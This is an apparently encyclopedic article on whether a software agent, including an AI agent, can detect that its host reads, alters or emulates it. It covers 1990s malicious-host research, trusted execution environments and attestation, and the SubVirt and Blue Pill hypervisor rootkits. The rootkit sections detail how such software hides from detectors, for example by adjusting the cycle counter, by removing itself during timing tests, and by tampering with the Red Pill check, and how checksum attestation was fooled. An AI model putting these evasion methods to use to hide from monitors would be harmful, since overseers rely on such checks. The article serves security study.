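# Can a software agent detect that its host controls it? What trusted execution environments do and do not guarantee

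## A program and the machine that runs it

A software agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf or on its own account. It might compare air fares, trade shares, or use a language model to answer a customer's mail. Like any program, it needs a host, meaning a computer and the system software that gives programs memory and carries their messages. Someone other than the agent's owner often runs the host. This platform operator, today typically a cloud company, controls the machine's firmware, physical surroundings, and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines and sits beneath their operating systems). A hardware vendor such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA supplies the processor.

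Computer scientists have asked since the 1990s whether an agent can detect interference by the parties that control its machine. An ordinary program on an ordinary computer mostly cannot, because any evidence it could use comes through the machine it is trying to check. Processor makers have since added the trusted execution environment (TEE), a feature that isolates a program from the machine's other software and lets it prove to a remote party what code the machine loaded. TEEs partly change the answer, though mostly for people outside the machine.

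AI agents have made the question more pressing. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for such agents, notes that the agents hold credentials and accumulate private information over many sessions. A cloud provider with access to the hypervisor can read the language model's weights and the user's text unencrypted, whatever protection the application adds.

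### What the operator and the vendor can do

On an ordinary computer, the operator can read the agent's memory, including any password in it. The operator can also pause the agent for any length of time, switch it off, copy it and run the copies at the same time, or roll it back, which means restoring a saved earlier state and discarding everything since. The time of day, random numbers, files and network messages all reach the agent through software the operator controls, so the operator can falsify any of them.

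The US standards agency NIST listed many of these powers in a 1999 report, since withdrawn but still a useful list of what can go wrong. A host can watch every instruction the agent executes. It can delay a stock-market order until the price has moved, change a "sell" message to "buy", or terminate the agent without notifying anyone. It can also run the agent on a modified virtual machine that produces wrong results, which the agent may never detect.

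The hardware vendor normally has no access to a machine once it has sold the chip, so it cannot simply pause or copy a particular agent. But it decides what each instruction does, signs the microcode (code inside the processor that defines how some instructions behave), and certifies the keys its processors use to prove they are genuine. A dishonest vendor could in principle build a processor that leaks memory, returns false times or predictable "random" numbers, or stops on a hidden signal. To copy an agent or roll it back, the vendor would usually need the operator's help as well, since someone has to store the old state and restore it.

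### Malicious hosts in the 1990s

Researchers first studied the problem thoroughly in work on mobile agents, which are programs that move from one computer to another while they run. Sending a small program to search a large remote database can be more efficient than transferring the data to the program. But a mobile agent ends up running on machines that belong to strangers, and sometimes to competitors.

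*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) gives an example of the harm a malicious host can do. A customer's agent visits the server of airline A, then that of airline B, and books the better flight. Airline B can raise A's fares in the agent's memory, or move the agent's program counter (the record of which instruction comes next) to the code that books with B. If B is cheaper, airline A can change the number of seats to reserve from two to 100. The agent then goes on to B and books 100 seats, and B turns real customers away from a flight it believes is full.

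Farmer and colleagues then list what they think nobody can establish when an adversary owns the host. One item is whether the interpreter, the program on the host that executes the agent, is genuine. The host's owner is unlikely to let a visitor log in and inspect it. A checking tool that runs on the same host may itself have been doctored, and checking that tool raises the same problem. Test programs fail too, because a competent cheat will have designed the changes to matter only in unusual but important circumstances, and testers miss plenty of bugs that nobody was trying to hide. The agent's owner usually can't check its answer against the right one either, because an owner who already knew the right answer would have had no reason to send the agent.

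The same paper concludes that an agent cannot carry a usable secret key onto an untrusted host ("Someone will peek"). No system can therefore reliably tell an agent from its clone, since the two have the same code and the same signed data, and neither has its own key to sign with. Yee (1997) likewise argued in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* that, with standard methods, an agent cannot keep a key secret from a malicious server, because the server can access the agent's complete internal state. Yee added that the integrity of the computation, meaning whether it runs as written, is perhaps even more critical than its privacy.

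Hohl (1998), in *A Model of Attacks of Malicious Hosts Against Mobile Agents*, tried to describe this control precisely enough for proofs. The model has two machines. One executes the agent and exposes every component of that execution to outside access. The other runs an attack program that uses this access to control the agent. Hohl cautioned that it was not clear whether researchers had identified all the possible attacks, and that caution still applies to lists of this kind.

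### Computing with encrypted functions

In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin showed that at least some programs can keep their computation private from their host without tamper-resistant hardware, which many researchers in the 1990s had believed was necessary. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle describe the general scheme in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* (2003). Alice has a function *f* and Bob has an input *x*. Alice encrypts the function and sends Bob the encrypted version, *E(f)*. Bob runs *E(f)* on *x* without learning what *f* is and returns the output, which Alice decrypts to get *f(x)*.

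For example, suppose Alice wants Bob to compute *f(x)* = 3*x*² + 5 for his input, 4. She uses an encryption scheme that lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by a known one, without decrypting anything. She sends Bob the numbers 3 and 5 in encrypted form. He multiplies the encrypted 3 by 16 (4²), adds the encrypted 5, and sends back an encrypted 53. He knows that the function is quadratic, but he learns neither its coefficients nor the result. Sander and Tschudin's method covered polynomials like this one, but not arbitrary programs.

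The technique hides the function and the result. It leaves a good deal open:

- Bob can refuse to run the program, or run it again and again. NIST noted that encrypted functions do not prevent denial of service or replay.
- Bob can put in 7 when the true value is 4. Alice gets a correct calculation from a false input.
- Bob must not learn the output. Algesheimer and colleagues (2001), in *Cryptographic security for mobile code*, showed that the approach only works if the originator alone learns the result. If the host also gets to see outputs, it can try one input after another, work out what the function does, and return whichever answer suits it best.

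The restriction on outputs is the most damaging for an agent that has to act where it runs, because buying a ticket from an airline means giving the airline something it can read. Algesheimer and colleagues argue that some minimal trust in a third party is then unavoidable. They propose an independent online service that performs part of the computation without learning what the computation is.

Signing raises a further difficulty, because if the hidden function signs with Alice's private key, Bob cannot extract the key but may not need to, since he can feed the function any document he likes. Sander and Tschudin proposed fusing the signature routine with a function that limits what the host can sign. Claessens and colleagues describe a version that uses RSA, the public-key system in which a signature on a number *h* is *h*ᵈ mod *n*, with *d* as the private key. Let *h* be a hash (a short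 digital fingerprint) of Alice's identity and her conditions, such as a maximum price. The agent carries *h* and its signature *k* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*. The airline turns its offer into a number *x* and computes *h*ˣ and *k*ˣ. Since *k*ˣ = (*h*ˣ)ᵈ mod *n*, the airline now has a valid signature on *h*ˣ, a number that ties its offer to Alice's conditions. It cannot use what the agent carries to sign anything else, but it can sign as many offers as it likes within those conditions.

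Later schemes for fully homomorphic encryption extended the idea to arbitrary computations. The main obstacle now is computational overhead. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of this and related cryptographic methods at roughly 100 to 10,000 times ordinary computation, which makes them too slow for interactive use of large language models.

Other researchers used hardware. In *Bennet's Research Summary*, Yee describes the companion work to *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* on secure coprocessors. A secure coprocessor is a small computer with tamper sensors that plugs into the host and erases its own memory when someone tries to probe it. Each device has a public key that its manufacturer certifies, and users can encrypt code so that only that device can run it. The scheme assumes that everyone trusts the manufacturer. Wilhelm and colleagues (1998), in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile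 Agent Systems*, were more careful about that assumption and proposed tamper-proof hardware that would divide the trust among several parties, each responsible for one task.

Hohl (2000), in *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States*, observed that no manufacturer was making such devices for agents, because no commercial application called for them. Hohlfeld, Ojha and Yee (2002), in *Security in the Sanctuary System*, settled for a practical compromise in which certificates about each server's security let an agent avoid hosts its owner would distrust, and tamper-evident logs help the owner detect trouble the agent could not avoid. A market has since developed. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organizations had TEE-based computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

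### Being able to interfere, and doing it

Whether an operator or vendor *could* interfere depends on the system's design, so one can usually settle it in advance by checking who administers the machine, what protection the processor offers, and what that protection covers. On a rented virtual machine without a TEE, they could. But one cannot tell from the specifications whether somebody *is* interfering at this moment.

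Many sensible precautions are based only on what an operator is able to do. Farmer and colleagues expected the airline agent to make only a reservation and the customer to pay separately from a trusted machine. They also advised that an agent's critical decisions be made on neutral hosts. NIST similarly suggested that a "window shopping" agent travel while a stationary agent at home signs the receipts. Neither precaution requires anyone to detect misuse by the operator, which is a large part of their appeal because detection is hard. How hard it is depends on what the operator is doing.

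Reading is the hardest to catch. A program's next state depends on its current state and its input, and on nothing else:

next state = *F*(current state, input)

Copying the agent's memory to another disk does not change what the agent computes, so the agent cannot detect the copying by inspecting its state later. Reading the memory may take time, but the agent gets the time from a clock that the operator controls. Similarly, an agent paused between two instructions has no state in which to register the gap. Rolling back is worse still, because a restored agent has only the memories it had when the operator saved it.

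When a host reads an agent, the consequences may show up elsewhere. Hohl considers a host that reads an agent's secret key and uses it to decrypt the agent's messages. In principle, some harmful act follows sooner or later, and Hohl argues that if none ever does, the reading did not matter. In practice, the owner would have to notice the harm, work out which host was to blame, and prove it.

A host that alters an agent sometimes leaves a trace in it. Hohl compares the agent's actual state with a reference state, which is the state an honest host would have produced. A mismatch shows that the host changed the agent's data or executed its code wrongly. There are several ways to get a basis for comparison. Farmer and colleagues wrote rules that any valid state must satisfy. Giovanni Vigna had each host log the execution and sign a hash of the log, so that a suspicious owner could later demand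 the log and rerun the agent. Catherine Meadows suggested planting dummy data that an honest host would have no reason to touch.

All of these checks miss some alterations. Suppose an agent collects prices from several shops, keeps the lowest and deletes the rest. If the host changes the prices before the deletion, the final state is still consistent, so rules about valid states don't detect the change. Rerunning the agent from the log helps only if the log records the true inputs. Hohl states that comparison with a reference state detects neither a host that reads the agent's data nor one that gives it false inputs, and a patient operator would likely choose those two attacks.

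### Why a test on the inside cannot settle it

A general argument underlies these failures. Farmer and colleagues give much of it informally, but it is easy to state exactly. Let *V* be everything the agent receives while it runs: the results of its instructions, the contents of its memory, clock readings, random numbers and network messages. Any test the agent performs is a rule *D* that turns *V* into a verdict. Suppose an interfering host can produce the same *V*, with the same probabilities, as an honest machine. Then *D* gives each verdict with the same probability on both machines. A test that flags 60% of interfering hosts also flags 60% of honest ones, and no choice of *D* changes this. If the imitation is slightly imperfect, so that the probability of any event differs by at most a small amount *ε* between the two cases, then the rate at which the test flags interfering hosts exceeds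 the rate at which it flags honest ones by at most *ε*.

The argument's assumption that the host does not tamper with the test favors the agent. A host that controls memory can also let the test run and then overwrite a result of "interference".

An operator would find it difficult to disguise an emulator perfectly as a bare physical machine. But cloud customers already expect their software to run on a hypervisor. An operator who uses that hypervisor to read memory has very little to imitate, because the machine has the same components in the same places whether or not the operator is reading memory.

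Some numbers make the consequence plain. Say an agent's owner puts the chance of interference at 10%, and has a test that honest hosts pass 99% of the time. The host passes. If an interfering host is a perfect imitator, it too passes 99% of the time, and Bayes' rule gives

(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.10

so the owner is back at 10%. If an interfering host would pass only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives

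(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. A failed test would have been just as informative in the other direction, and would have raised the chance of interference to about 91%. Against the perfect imitator a failure, like a pass, leaves it at 10%.

The owner will rarely know which sort of adversary to expect. Suppose the 10% chance of interference is split evenly between perfect imitators and clumsy adversaries. One pass lowers the chance of interference to about 5.5%. A long run of independent passes rules out almost all the clumsy hosts and leaves the chance near 5.3%. Further tests cannot lower it because perfect imitators always pass. After a good record on internal tests, the owner's estimate therefore depends mostly on how likely they thought a competent adversary was to begin with.

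The whole argument assumes that the host can reproduce what an honest machine would show. Useful evidence has to come from something that prevents the host from doing this. The three candidates are a secret the host lacks, a limit on the host's speed or resources, and a party outside the host.

A secret key works because a host cannot forge a signature without it, but an agent on an ordinary host cannot hide one. NIST describes an early partial solution by Yee. The agent starts out with a list of keys, uses one to seal its results at each host, and destroys that key before moving on. A malicious host later on the route then lacks the keys needed to rewrite earlier results. Only the owner, who has a copy of the keys, can check the seals, and the protection fails if an earlier host kept a copy of the keys and the agent returns to that host or visits another that colludes with it. TEEs keep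 the key in the processor, where the operator's software cannot reach it.

A limit on speed or resources can expose an emulator because imitating a machine takes extra work. Emulating a processor in software usually takes longer than running the real one, so a late answer can reveal the emulator if somebody knows how fast the real machine should be and has a clock the operator cannot adjust.

An outside party has its own view of events, which the host cannot edit. One proposal from the 1990s, which Hohl reviews, is to run each step of an agent's task on several independent hosts and take the majority result, so that cheating by any minority of them is tolerated. This requires several organizations that offer the same data and have no common interest in cheating, and such organizations may not exist for an airline's own fares.

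### How a trusted execution environment works

In a footnote, Farmer and colleagues allow one exception to their pessimistic conclusion. With some assurance about the host's hardware and operating system, one can ensure that a valid version of a program is running. TEEs are designed to provide the assurance about the hardware while requiring much less trust in the rest of the host. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) found that most secure processors had converged on one basic service despite many differences in design. The processor takes a program and an input, runs the program where nobody can interfere with it, and signs a statement identifying the program and its output. Suppose a bank will give an agent a payment key only if the agent runs unmodified inside a TEE on a cloud company's machine. The procedure goes roughly as follows.

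1. The operator's software asks the processor to set up a protected region and load the agent into it. In Intel's SGX design the region holds a single program, and its name is an enclave. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, operating system included, which makes it a confidential virtual machine. From then on the processor blocks other software, even the hypervisor, from reading or changing what is inside.

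2. Data that leaves the processor chip for the memory modules goes through an encryption circuit, whose key stays in the processor. Somebody who taps the memory gets scrambled data. (Encryption alone does not guarantee freshness, meaning that data read back is the latest version written and not an older scrambled copy.)

3. As the agent loads, the processor computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and its settings. Changing a single byte of the code gives a different measurement.

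4. Once running, the agent generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, inside the region. It then requests a quote. This is a signed statement containing the measurement and some data that the agent chooses, in this case its new public key and a random number that the bank has just sent. The signature comes from the attestation key, a secret key that the hardware guards.

5. A chain of certificates accompanies the quote. The attestation key has a certificate from another key, which may have one from a third, and the chain ends at a root key belonging to the hardware vendor. The bank already has the public half of that root key and checks each signature in turn.

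6. The bank, in the role of verifier, also checks that the firmware is up to date, that its random number is in the quote (which rules out an old quote), and that the measurement matches the version of the agent it has approved. If everything fits, it encrypts the payment key with the agent's new public key and sends it off.

The whole exchange is called remote attestation. The cloud company relays every message but cannot read the secrets, because the private key that decrypts the bank's last message exists only inside the protected region.

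Cryptographers often prove a protocol secure by describing a simulator, an imaginary program that intercepts an adversary's messages and modifies them without the adversary being able to tell. Pass and colleagues found that this method broke down with attested messages, because the simulator has no signing key and must pass them on unchanged. To complete their proofs, they had to write special trapdoors into the protected programs that only the simulator could open. An interfering host without the key has the same limitation, so it can deliver or withhold a genuine quote but cannot create one.

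### What attestation promises and what it leaves out

A trusted execution environment (TEE) that works as designed isolates a program from the machine's other software and lets a verifier check which code the processor loaded. People often take "trusted" to mean more than that.

A trusted execution environment does not guarantee availability, because the operator can still cut the power or disconnect the network. Pass and colleagues showed mathematically how this limits fairness, the requirement that either both parties to a joint computation get their results or neither does. Without trusted clocks in the secure processors, fairness cannot be guaranteed for computations in general. With trusted clocks, two parties can achieve it, but only if both own such a processor.

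Attestation also doesn't guarantee that the code is correct. A measurement identifies the program, including any bugs, so an agent that emails its passwords to anyone who asks can still have a valid quote. The verifier needs another reason to trust the code, such as having read it.

A TEE also doesn't guarantee that a program's inputs are genuine. For a typical AI agent, Forough and colleagues place the model, its local memory, its credentials and the checks it applies before using a tool inside the protected boundary. External storage, the tools themselves and outside services are outside it or only partly inside. If an agent in a TEE reads a doctored web page, its code will run as written, but on doctored input. A standard quote also omits the machine's physical location, so a verifier can't tell from the quote whether the machine is in a guarded data center.

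The table compares an agent on an ordinary host with one in a TEE, assuming the TEE has no flaws and the vendor is honest.

| The operator tries to | Ordinary host | TEE working as designed |
|---|---|---|
| read the agent's memory | succeeds | gets encrypted data, though timing and access patterns may leak information |
| alter the agent's code | succeeds | cannot alter it once loaded; altering it beforehand changes the measurement |
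| pause or slow the agent | succeeds | succeeds |
| copy the agent | succeeds | cannot copy its readable memory, but can start more instances of the same program |
| roll the agent back | succeeds | can restore old files from disk, unless the agent checks them against an outside record |
| feed it false inputs | succeeds | succeeds for anything from outside the protected region that carries no proof of origin |
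| switch it off | succeeds | succeeds |

The leak through timing and access patterns is a bigger exception than it may seem. According to Pass and colleagues, SGX was designed to defend against a restricted adversary: software that does not measure timing or watch which memory pages the enclave uses, and a physical attacker who can observe the memory's contents but not the addresses on the memory bus. Their theorems hold only if the adversary stays within the limits the processor's designers assumed, and the researchers decline to claim that any commercial processor provably meets their definition.

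Even a flawless quote gives the agent hardly any evidence, though it is useful to the verifier. Suppose the cloud company runs a second copy of the bank's agent in an emulator with no TEE underneath. This copy requests a quote and receives some bytes. It can check the signature, but the company controls the memory that holds the checking code and the vendor's root key, and can change either one. The bank does its checking on its own computer, which the company cannot reach.

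The agent can get some of this evidence indirectly, from the bank. If its code contains the bank's public key, the bank can send it a signed confirmation that its quote was valid, and the emulator cannot forge that message. This works only if the company leaves the copy's code unchanged. If the company replaces the bank's public key in the copy with its own, it can sign the confirmation itself, and the copy will accept it. This does not harm the bank, because no genuine quote contains that copy's public key and the bank will never send it the payment key.

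## Timing tests for a hidden hypervisor or altered code

Timing tests check for interference by measuring how long a computer takes to do something. They rely on a limit on the host's speed instead of a secret key, so they need no special hardware. Between 2003 and 2007, researchers tried using them to detect a hypervisor that an intruder had secretly installed beneath an operating system, and to convince a remote party that a program's code was unaltered.

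### SubVirt and Blue Pill

A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's activity on a computer. By 2006, rootkits and the programs that detect them both ran in the operating system's kernel, where neither had a built-in advantage. In *SubVirt* (2006), King, Chen and colleagues moved the rootkit one layer below the operating system. Their installer, which needs administrator privileges, changes the boot sequence so that a hypervisor loads first and then starts the victim's operating system inside a virtual machine. The hypervisor can read every keystroke, disk block and network packet, while software in the virtual machine can't access the hypervisor's files or memory.

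King and colleagues built one version of their rootkit for Windows XP and another for Linux. In one demonstration, a phishing website ran in a second operating system on the victim's computer. In another, the rootkit captured passwords as the user typed them. The Linux version could fake a shutdown by putting the computer into low-power sleep, with the fans and disks off, though on some computers the power light would blink or change color.

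They acknowledged that the disguise was imperfect. A hypervisor uses processor time, memory and disk space, and its virtual devices differ from the real ones. They found partial remedies, such as reporting the rootkit's disk sectors as damaged. A hypervisor can also slow the system clock to hide the time it takes, but a user can detect this by comparing the clock with a wristwatch.

They also pointed out that a hypervisor can tamper with the detector. They demonstrated this on Red Pill, a small program that recognizes virtual machines by reading the address of a certain table from the processor. They added 104 lines of code to their hypervisor so that it detected when Windows loaded Red Pill and returned the address a physical machine would have given.

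Later in 2006 Joanna Rutkowska, a researcher at the security firm COSEINC, presented Blue Pill, which used AMD's new virtualization instructions to move a running copy of Windows into a virtual machine without a restart. Its very thin hypervisor did not virtualize the graphics card or other devices, so there was no odd virtual hardware to notice. Naraine (2006) reported the strongest claim about it in *Blue Pill Prototype Creates 100% Undetectable Malware*. Rutkowska was a little more careful in her slides, *Subverting Vista Kernel For Fun And Profit* (2006), where she wrote that Blue Pill "should be undetectable in any practical way (when fully implemented)". It was meant to stay hidden even from people who had its code, an idea taken from cryptography, where a good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works.

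Rutkowska discussed the obvious timing test in the same slides. On AMD processors, one bit in a register called EFER shows whether virtualization is switched on. Blue Pill had to intercept every read of that register to report "off", and an intercepted read takes longer than a normal one. A detector could therefore time a few million reads of the register. But software usually measures short times with the processor's cycle counter, and the hypervisor can subtract the added time from the counter. Only an external stopwatch would then reveal the delay, and Rutkowska doubted that any company would check 1,000 computers with a stopwatch several times a day. She listed the clock adjustment as future work.

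### Why hypervisors leave traces

Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, several of whom worked on commercial hypervisors, replied in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (2007) that hiding a hypervisor from a determined detector was impractical and would remain so. They argued that running ordinary software correctly and fast often conflicts with looking like physical hardware. They sorted the differences between virtual and physical machines into logical, resource and timing discrepancies.

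Logical discrepancies are differences in what the machine does. VMware's virtual machines always presented the same old Intel chipset, so a program might find two AMD processors and 8 GB of memory on an Intel motherboard from the 1990s. A thin hypervisor like Blue Pill avoids this mismatch, but the processors' virtualization features had gaps of their own. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a detector for AMD virtualization in under 100 lines of code that exploited the way it handled one kind of debugging event.

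Resource discrepancies arise because the hypervisor shares the processor with the system it is hiding from. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations in memory. It keeps recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Garfinkel and colleagues measured the size of this cache twice:

1. The detector reads from many virtual addresses, which fills the cache with their translations.
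2. It changes the translation tables in memory so that the same addresses point to different data, but does not tell the processor to refresh the cache.
3. It reads the addresses again. Old data means that the old translation was still in the cache, and new data means that it was not. Counting the old results gives the cache's apparent size.
4. It repeats the measurement, this time mixing in instructions that a hypervisor has to intercept.

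If there is a hypervisor, its own address translations push out some of the detector's, so the second count is lower, perhaps 28 entries instead of 32. The test doesn't use a clock, so the hypervisor can't defeat it by falsifying the time. The hypervisor could simulate a cache of the right size, but the detector can run similar tests on the data and instruction caches. To pass them all, the hypervisor would have to simulate every memory access, which would be extremely slow and make it much easier to detect by timing.

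A hypervisor can make some operations suspiciously fast. Reading a register on a physical device might take 100 cycles, while reading a virtual register in the processor's cache might take one. Virtual access times can also vary more from one run to the next. If a hypervisor adds random delays to blur the measurements, the extra variation can itself be measured.

The neatest of their timing tests compares the speeds of two threads instead of reading a clock. One thread repeatedly executes NOP, an instruction that does nothing, and counts the executions. A second thread, on another processor, does the same with CPUID, which returns a description of the processor and which hypervisors intercept. The hypervisor never gets control during the NOPs, so it cannot slow them down. A third thread compares the counts.

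*Don't Tell Joanna, The Virtualized Rootkit Is Dead* (Ptacek, Goldsmith and Lawson, 2007) gives the time for CPUID as about 200 cycles on a clean machine and about 40,000 under a hypervisor rootkit. At one NOP per cycle, the first thread executes about 200 NOPs per CPUID on the clean machine and about 40,000 under the rootkit, and resetting the cycle counter doesn't change either count.

A hypervisor can defeat all of these tests together only by simulating the whole machine cycle by cycle. Garfinkel and colleagues put the slowdown from this at about 25,000 times, so a one-second task would take nearly seven hours. For simulators that get the results right but not the timing, they put it at about 10 times.

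### Blue Pill's countermeasures

The challengers and Rutkowska met at the Black Hat security conference in August 2007. Ptacek and colleagues conceded that a hypervisor could defeat the direct test with about five lines of code that adjust the cycle counter. They recommended combining many indirect tests, with a trusted clock on another machine as a backup.

Rutkowska and Tereshkin responded in *IsGameOver() Anyone?* (2007). They reported that simply shifting the cycle counter had not worked well in practice, because the time needed to enter and leave the hypervisor varied. Their better idea, Blue Chicken, was to remove the hypervisor during timing tests. A clock reached over a network is accurate only to about 10 milliseconds, so a detector using one has to repeat the intercepted instruction thousands of times. With the figures above and a 2 GHz processor, each interception adds about 20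 microseconds, so it takes 5,000 of them to add a clear tenth of a second. When Blue Chicken detected such a burst, it removed the hypervisor, let the test run on the bare machine, and restored the hypervisor some tens of milliseconds later. A detector could keep Blue Pill away by running the test continuously, but keeping it away half the time would take about half the processor's time.

They also found a fault in the TLB test, at least on AMD's processors. These had a second TLB level with 512 entries besides the 32 in the first, and a simple version of the test left room there for the hypervisor's translations. But they accepted that a more careful version should work, and their proposed defense was only a sketch. They had no good answer to a test that used a race between two threads, which Edgar Barbosa had presented that July.

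Those who argued that a hidden hypervisor could be detected had the stronger case. Rutkowska and Tereshkin's own slides included the line "Nothing is 100% undetectable". But each test needed detailed knowledge of a particular processor, and a rootkit can evade any detector that runs only occasionally by removing itself during the test and returning afterward.

### Remote clocks as evidence

The hypervisor cannot reset a clock on someone else's machine. Garfinkel and colleagues argued that a program can use almost any contact with the outside world as a clock, even small variations in when network packets arrive. Slowing the local clocks then makes the hypervisor easier to detect, because it widens the gap between local and remote time.

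An agent can also stop the host from shortening the measured time by using a time server that signs its replies. The agent sends the server a fresh random number, and the server returns it with the current time and a digital signature. The agent then runs its test, sends a second random number, and gets a second signed time. The host can delay any of these messages, but delays only lengthen the interval between the two times, which can cause a false alarm.

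A host that supplies the agent's random numbers may know the second number in advance and use it to request the second timestamp before the test has finished. It can also replace the server's public key in the agent's memory, just as it could replace the bank's. A remote clock therefore gives much better evidence to someone at the clock than to the agent.

### What it means to find a hypervisor

Garfinkel and colleagues considered only hypervisors that avoid detection passively. They excluded any that modify the guest's code to disable the detector, because such a hypervisor would have to know about the detector beforehand. Assuming it lacks that knowledge is fair for a rootkit that meets a brand-new test on a stranger's computer, but poor for a platform operator, who normally receives the agent's code before running it and can look for the test in advance, much as SubVirt recognized Red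 Pill.

A bigger problem is that finding a hypervisor no longer reveals much, because legitimate virtualization is now common in the cloud. In 2007 Garfinkel and colleagues thought hypervisor rootkits rather pointless, since finding a hypervisor is easier than the very hard problem of working out whether a system is compromised. This is persuasive only for a machine that shouldn't have a hypervisor. Rutkowska objected at the time, telling eWEEK (2007) that a generic virtualization detector would be "completely pointless" once legitimate virtualization was common.

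The agent's owner would rather know whether the hypervisor is reading the agent's memory. A hypervisor can do this from another processor core without intercepting any of the agent's instructions, and interceptions are what most of these tests measure. The copying may slow the agent slightly by competing for access to memory, but other customers' programs do that too. One could still look for departures from a cloud company's usual timings. For that the owner needs a baseline from a host already known to be honest, and the company can change the timings for innocent reasons whenever it updates its software. (Some TEEs give an enclave better evidence of interruptions.)

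### Programs that checksum themselves

In software-based attestation, a verifier on another machine holds the clock and decides the result, so the host can't adjust either. The verifier asks the host to compute a checksum of the code that does the computing. A checksum is a number that depends on every byte of its input. A host that has altered the code can still produce the right checksum, but the extra work should make it miss a deadline.

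Kennell and Jamieson proposed such a test for ordinary computers with no added hardware in *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems* (2003). SWATT followed in 2004 for small embedded devices. Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, some of whom had developed SWATT, then presented the most fully described version, for PCs, in *Pioneer* (2005).

1. The verifier notes the time and sends the host a random number.
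2. The host runs the checksum code in a loop. Each step reads one word from the memory that holds the code and mixes it into a running total. The random number sets both the starting total and the order of the reads, so nobody can compute the answer beforehand.
3. The host sends back the result. The verifier rejects it if it is late. If it is on time, the verifier compares it with the correct value, which it computes from its own copy of the code.
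4. If the result is correct, the code that has just passed the test computes a hash of the program that the verifier wants to run, sends the hash, and starts the program.

An attacker who has changed a few words of memory could keep the originals elsewhere and substitute them whenever the loop reads those words. Because the loop reads memory in a random order, the attacker can't predict when this will happen and has to check every read, which adds time to each step.

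The random reads must also cover all the code. If the code has *n* words, the probability that *c* · *n* · ln *n* reads miss at least one word is at most 1/*n*^(*c*−1). For 1,000 words and *c* = 2, that means about 13,800 reads and a probability of at most one in 1,000.

The cheat can instead run altered code and checksum a clean copy stored at another address. To slow this down, Pioneer includes in the checksum the addresses the loop reads from and the places in the code it jumps to. Each step combines addition with exclusive-or (an operation on individual bits), so changing the order of the steps almost always changes the result. The cheat therefore can't save time by splitting the work among several processors.

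Repetition makes a tiny delay measurable from far away. Suppose cheating adds just one processor cycle to each step, and the loop runs 100 million times on a 3 GHz processor:

100,000,000 extra cycles ÷ 3,000,000,000 cycles per second ≈ 0.033 seconds

If network delays vary by about 1 millisecond, a delay of 33 milliseconds stands out. With only a million steps, the delay would be a third of a millisecond, and the verifier could easily miss it.

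Pioneer's real margin was smaller. The fastest attack that Seshadri and colleagues could devise added 0.6 cycles per step on a 2.8 GHz processor. They allowed 0.25 milliseconds for the network round trip and a tiny amount for the time an attacker could save by preparing the caches. They calculated that the attack's delay would exceed these allowances after 1.25 million steps, and doubled that to 2.5 million to be safe. With that many steps, the attack adds about 0.54 milliseconds to a run of about 49 milliseconds.

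Seshadri and colleagues tested the system from two places on a local network, for two hours each, with an honest run and a cheating run every two minutes. The verifier detected every cheating run. At the second location it also rejected 5 of 60 honest runs, because network delays were longer than expected. They suggested measuring the network delay just before each challenge.

### Attacks and replies

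Shankar, Chew and Tygar broke a reconstruction of Kennell and Jamieson's Genuinity scheme in *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software* (2004). They used a reconstruction because Kennell and Jamieson declined to share their code. Genuinity mixed details of the processor's internal state, such as TLB misses and the number of branches taken, into its checksum. Kennell and Jamieson thought these details would be too slow to simulate. Their test machine, a 133 MHz Pentium, took 7.93 seconds to answer. They set the deadline at 10.72 seconds, the time a purpose-built simulator took on a much faster 2.4 GHz machine.

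But someone cheating with a genuine 133 MHz machine doesn't need to simulate the processor. They only have to disguise a small change in the software, and they have 35% more time than an honest machine needs. In the reconstruction, the checksum code filled about half of its 4-kilobyte page of memory, and Shankar and colleagues put their own code in the empty half. Whenever the checksum read from that half, their code supplied a zero, as if the space were still empty. It passed all other reads through unchanged. The altered software produced the right checksum within the deadline and could then load any operating system. Shankar and colleagues concluded that schemes of this kind were unlikely to succeed without trusted hardware.

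Kennell seems to have moved some way toward that view. In *A practical method for authentication of remote computer systems* (2008), he again demonstrated a software-based procedure, but used its deficiencies to argue for a hardware version.

Pioneer has a much tighter deadline, but other attacks don't slow the loop it times. A processor has separate TLBs for instructions and data, and an attacker can make them translate the same address differently. The processor then executes altered code while the checksum reads the clean original. Seshadri and colleagues described this attack themselves and admitted that Pioneer did not stop it, though they outlined a defense. When Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi later presented a successor, *Conqueror*, they listed the attack among Pioneer's weaknesses and added that Pioneer did not account for hypervisor-based attackers.

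Keith Adams, a VMware engineer who later co-wrote *Compatibility is Not Transparency*, had raised similar objections in *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), published the month Pioneer appeared. He argued that an attacker could intercept the checksum code just before the loop, switch to a set of address translations that showed a clean kernel, and switch back at the end. This would add delay only twice per run, so network noise would hide it.

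Adams also disputed the assumption that a hypervisor must slow the test down. VMware replaced the slow instructions that turn interrupts on and off with a few fast ones. In a quick benchmark on his laptop, a loop containing one of them took about 9 cycles per iteration, which he estimated was 5 to 10 times faster than the hardware.

A commenter replied that Pioneer uses those instructions only during setup. The loop itself repeatedly reads the processor's status flags, and VMware's method could only make those reads slower. Adams agreed, but both thought that a processor with built-in virtualization might let a hypervisor avoid intercepting those reads. Pioneer assumes a processor without this feature, but it is now standard on server processors.

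In *On the Difficulty of Software-Based Attestation of Embedded Devices* (2009), Castelluccia and colleagues attacked SWATT and related schemes on small wireless sensors. One attack moved the malicious code out of program memory during the check and restored it afterward. Another compressed the legitimate program to make room for malicious code. Two of Pioneer's designers, Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, published a refutation.

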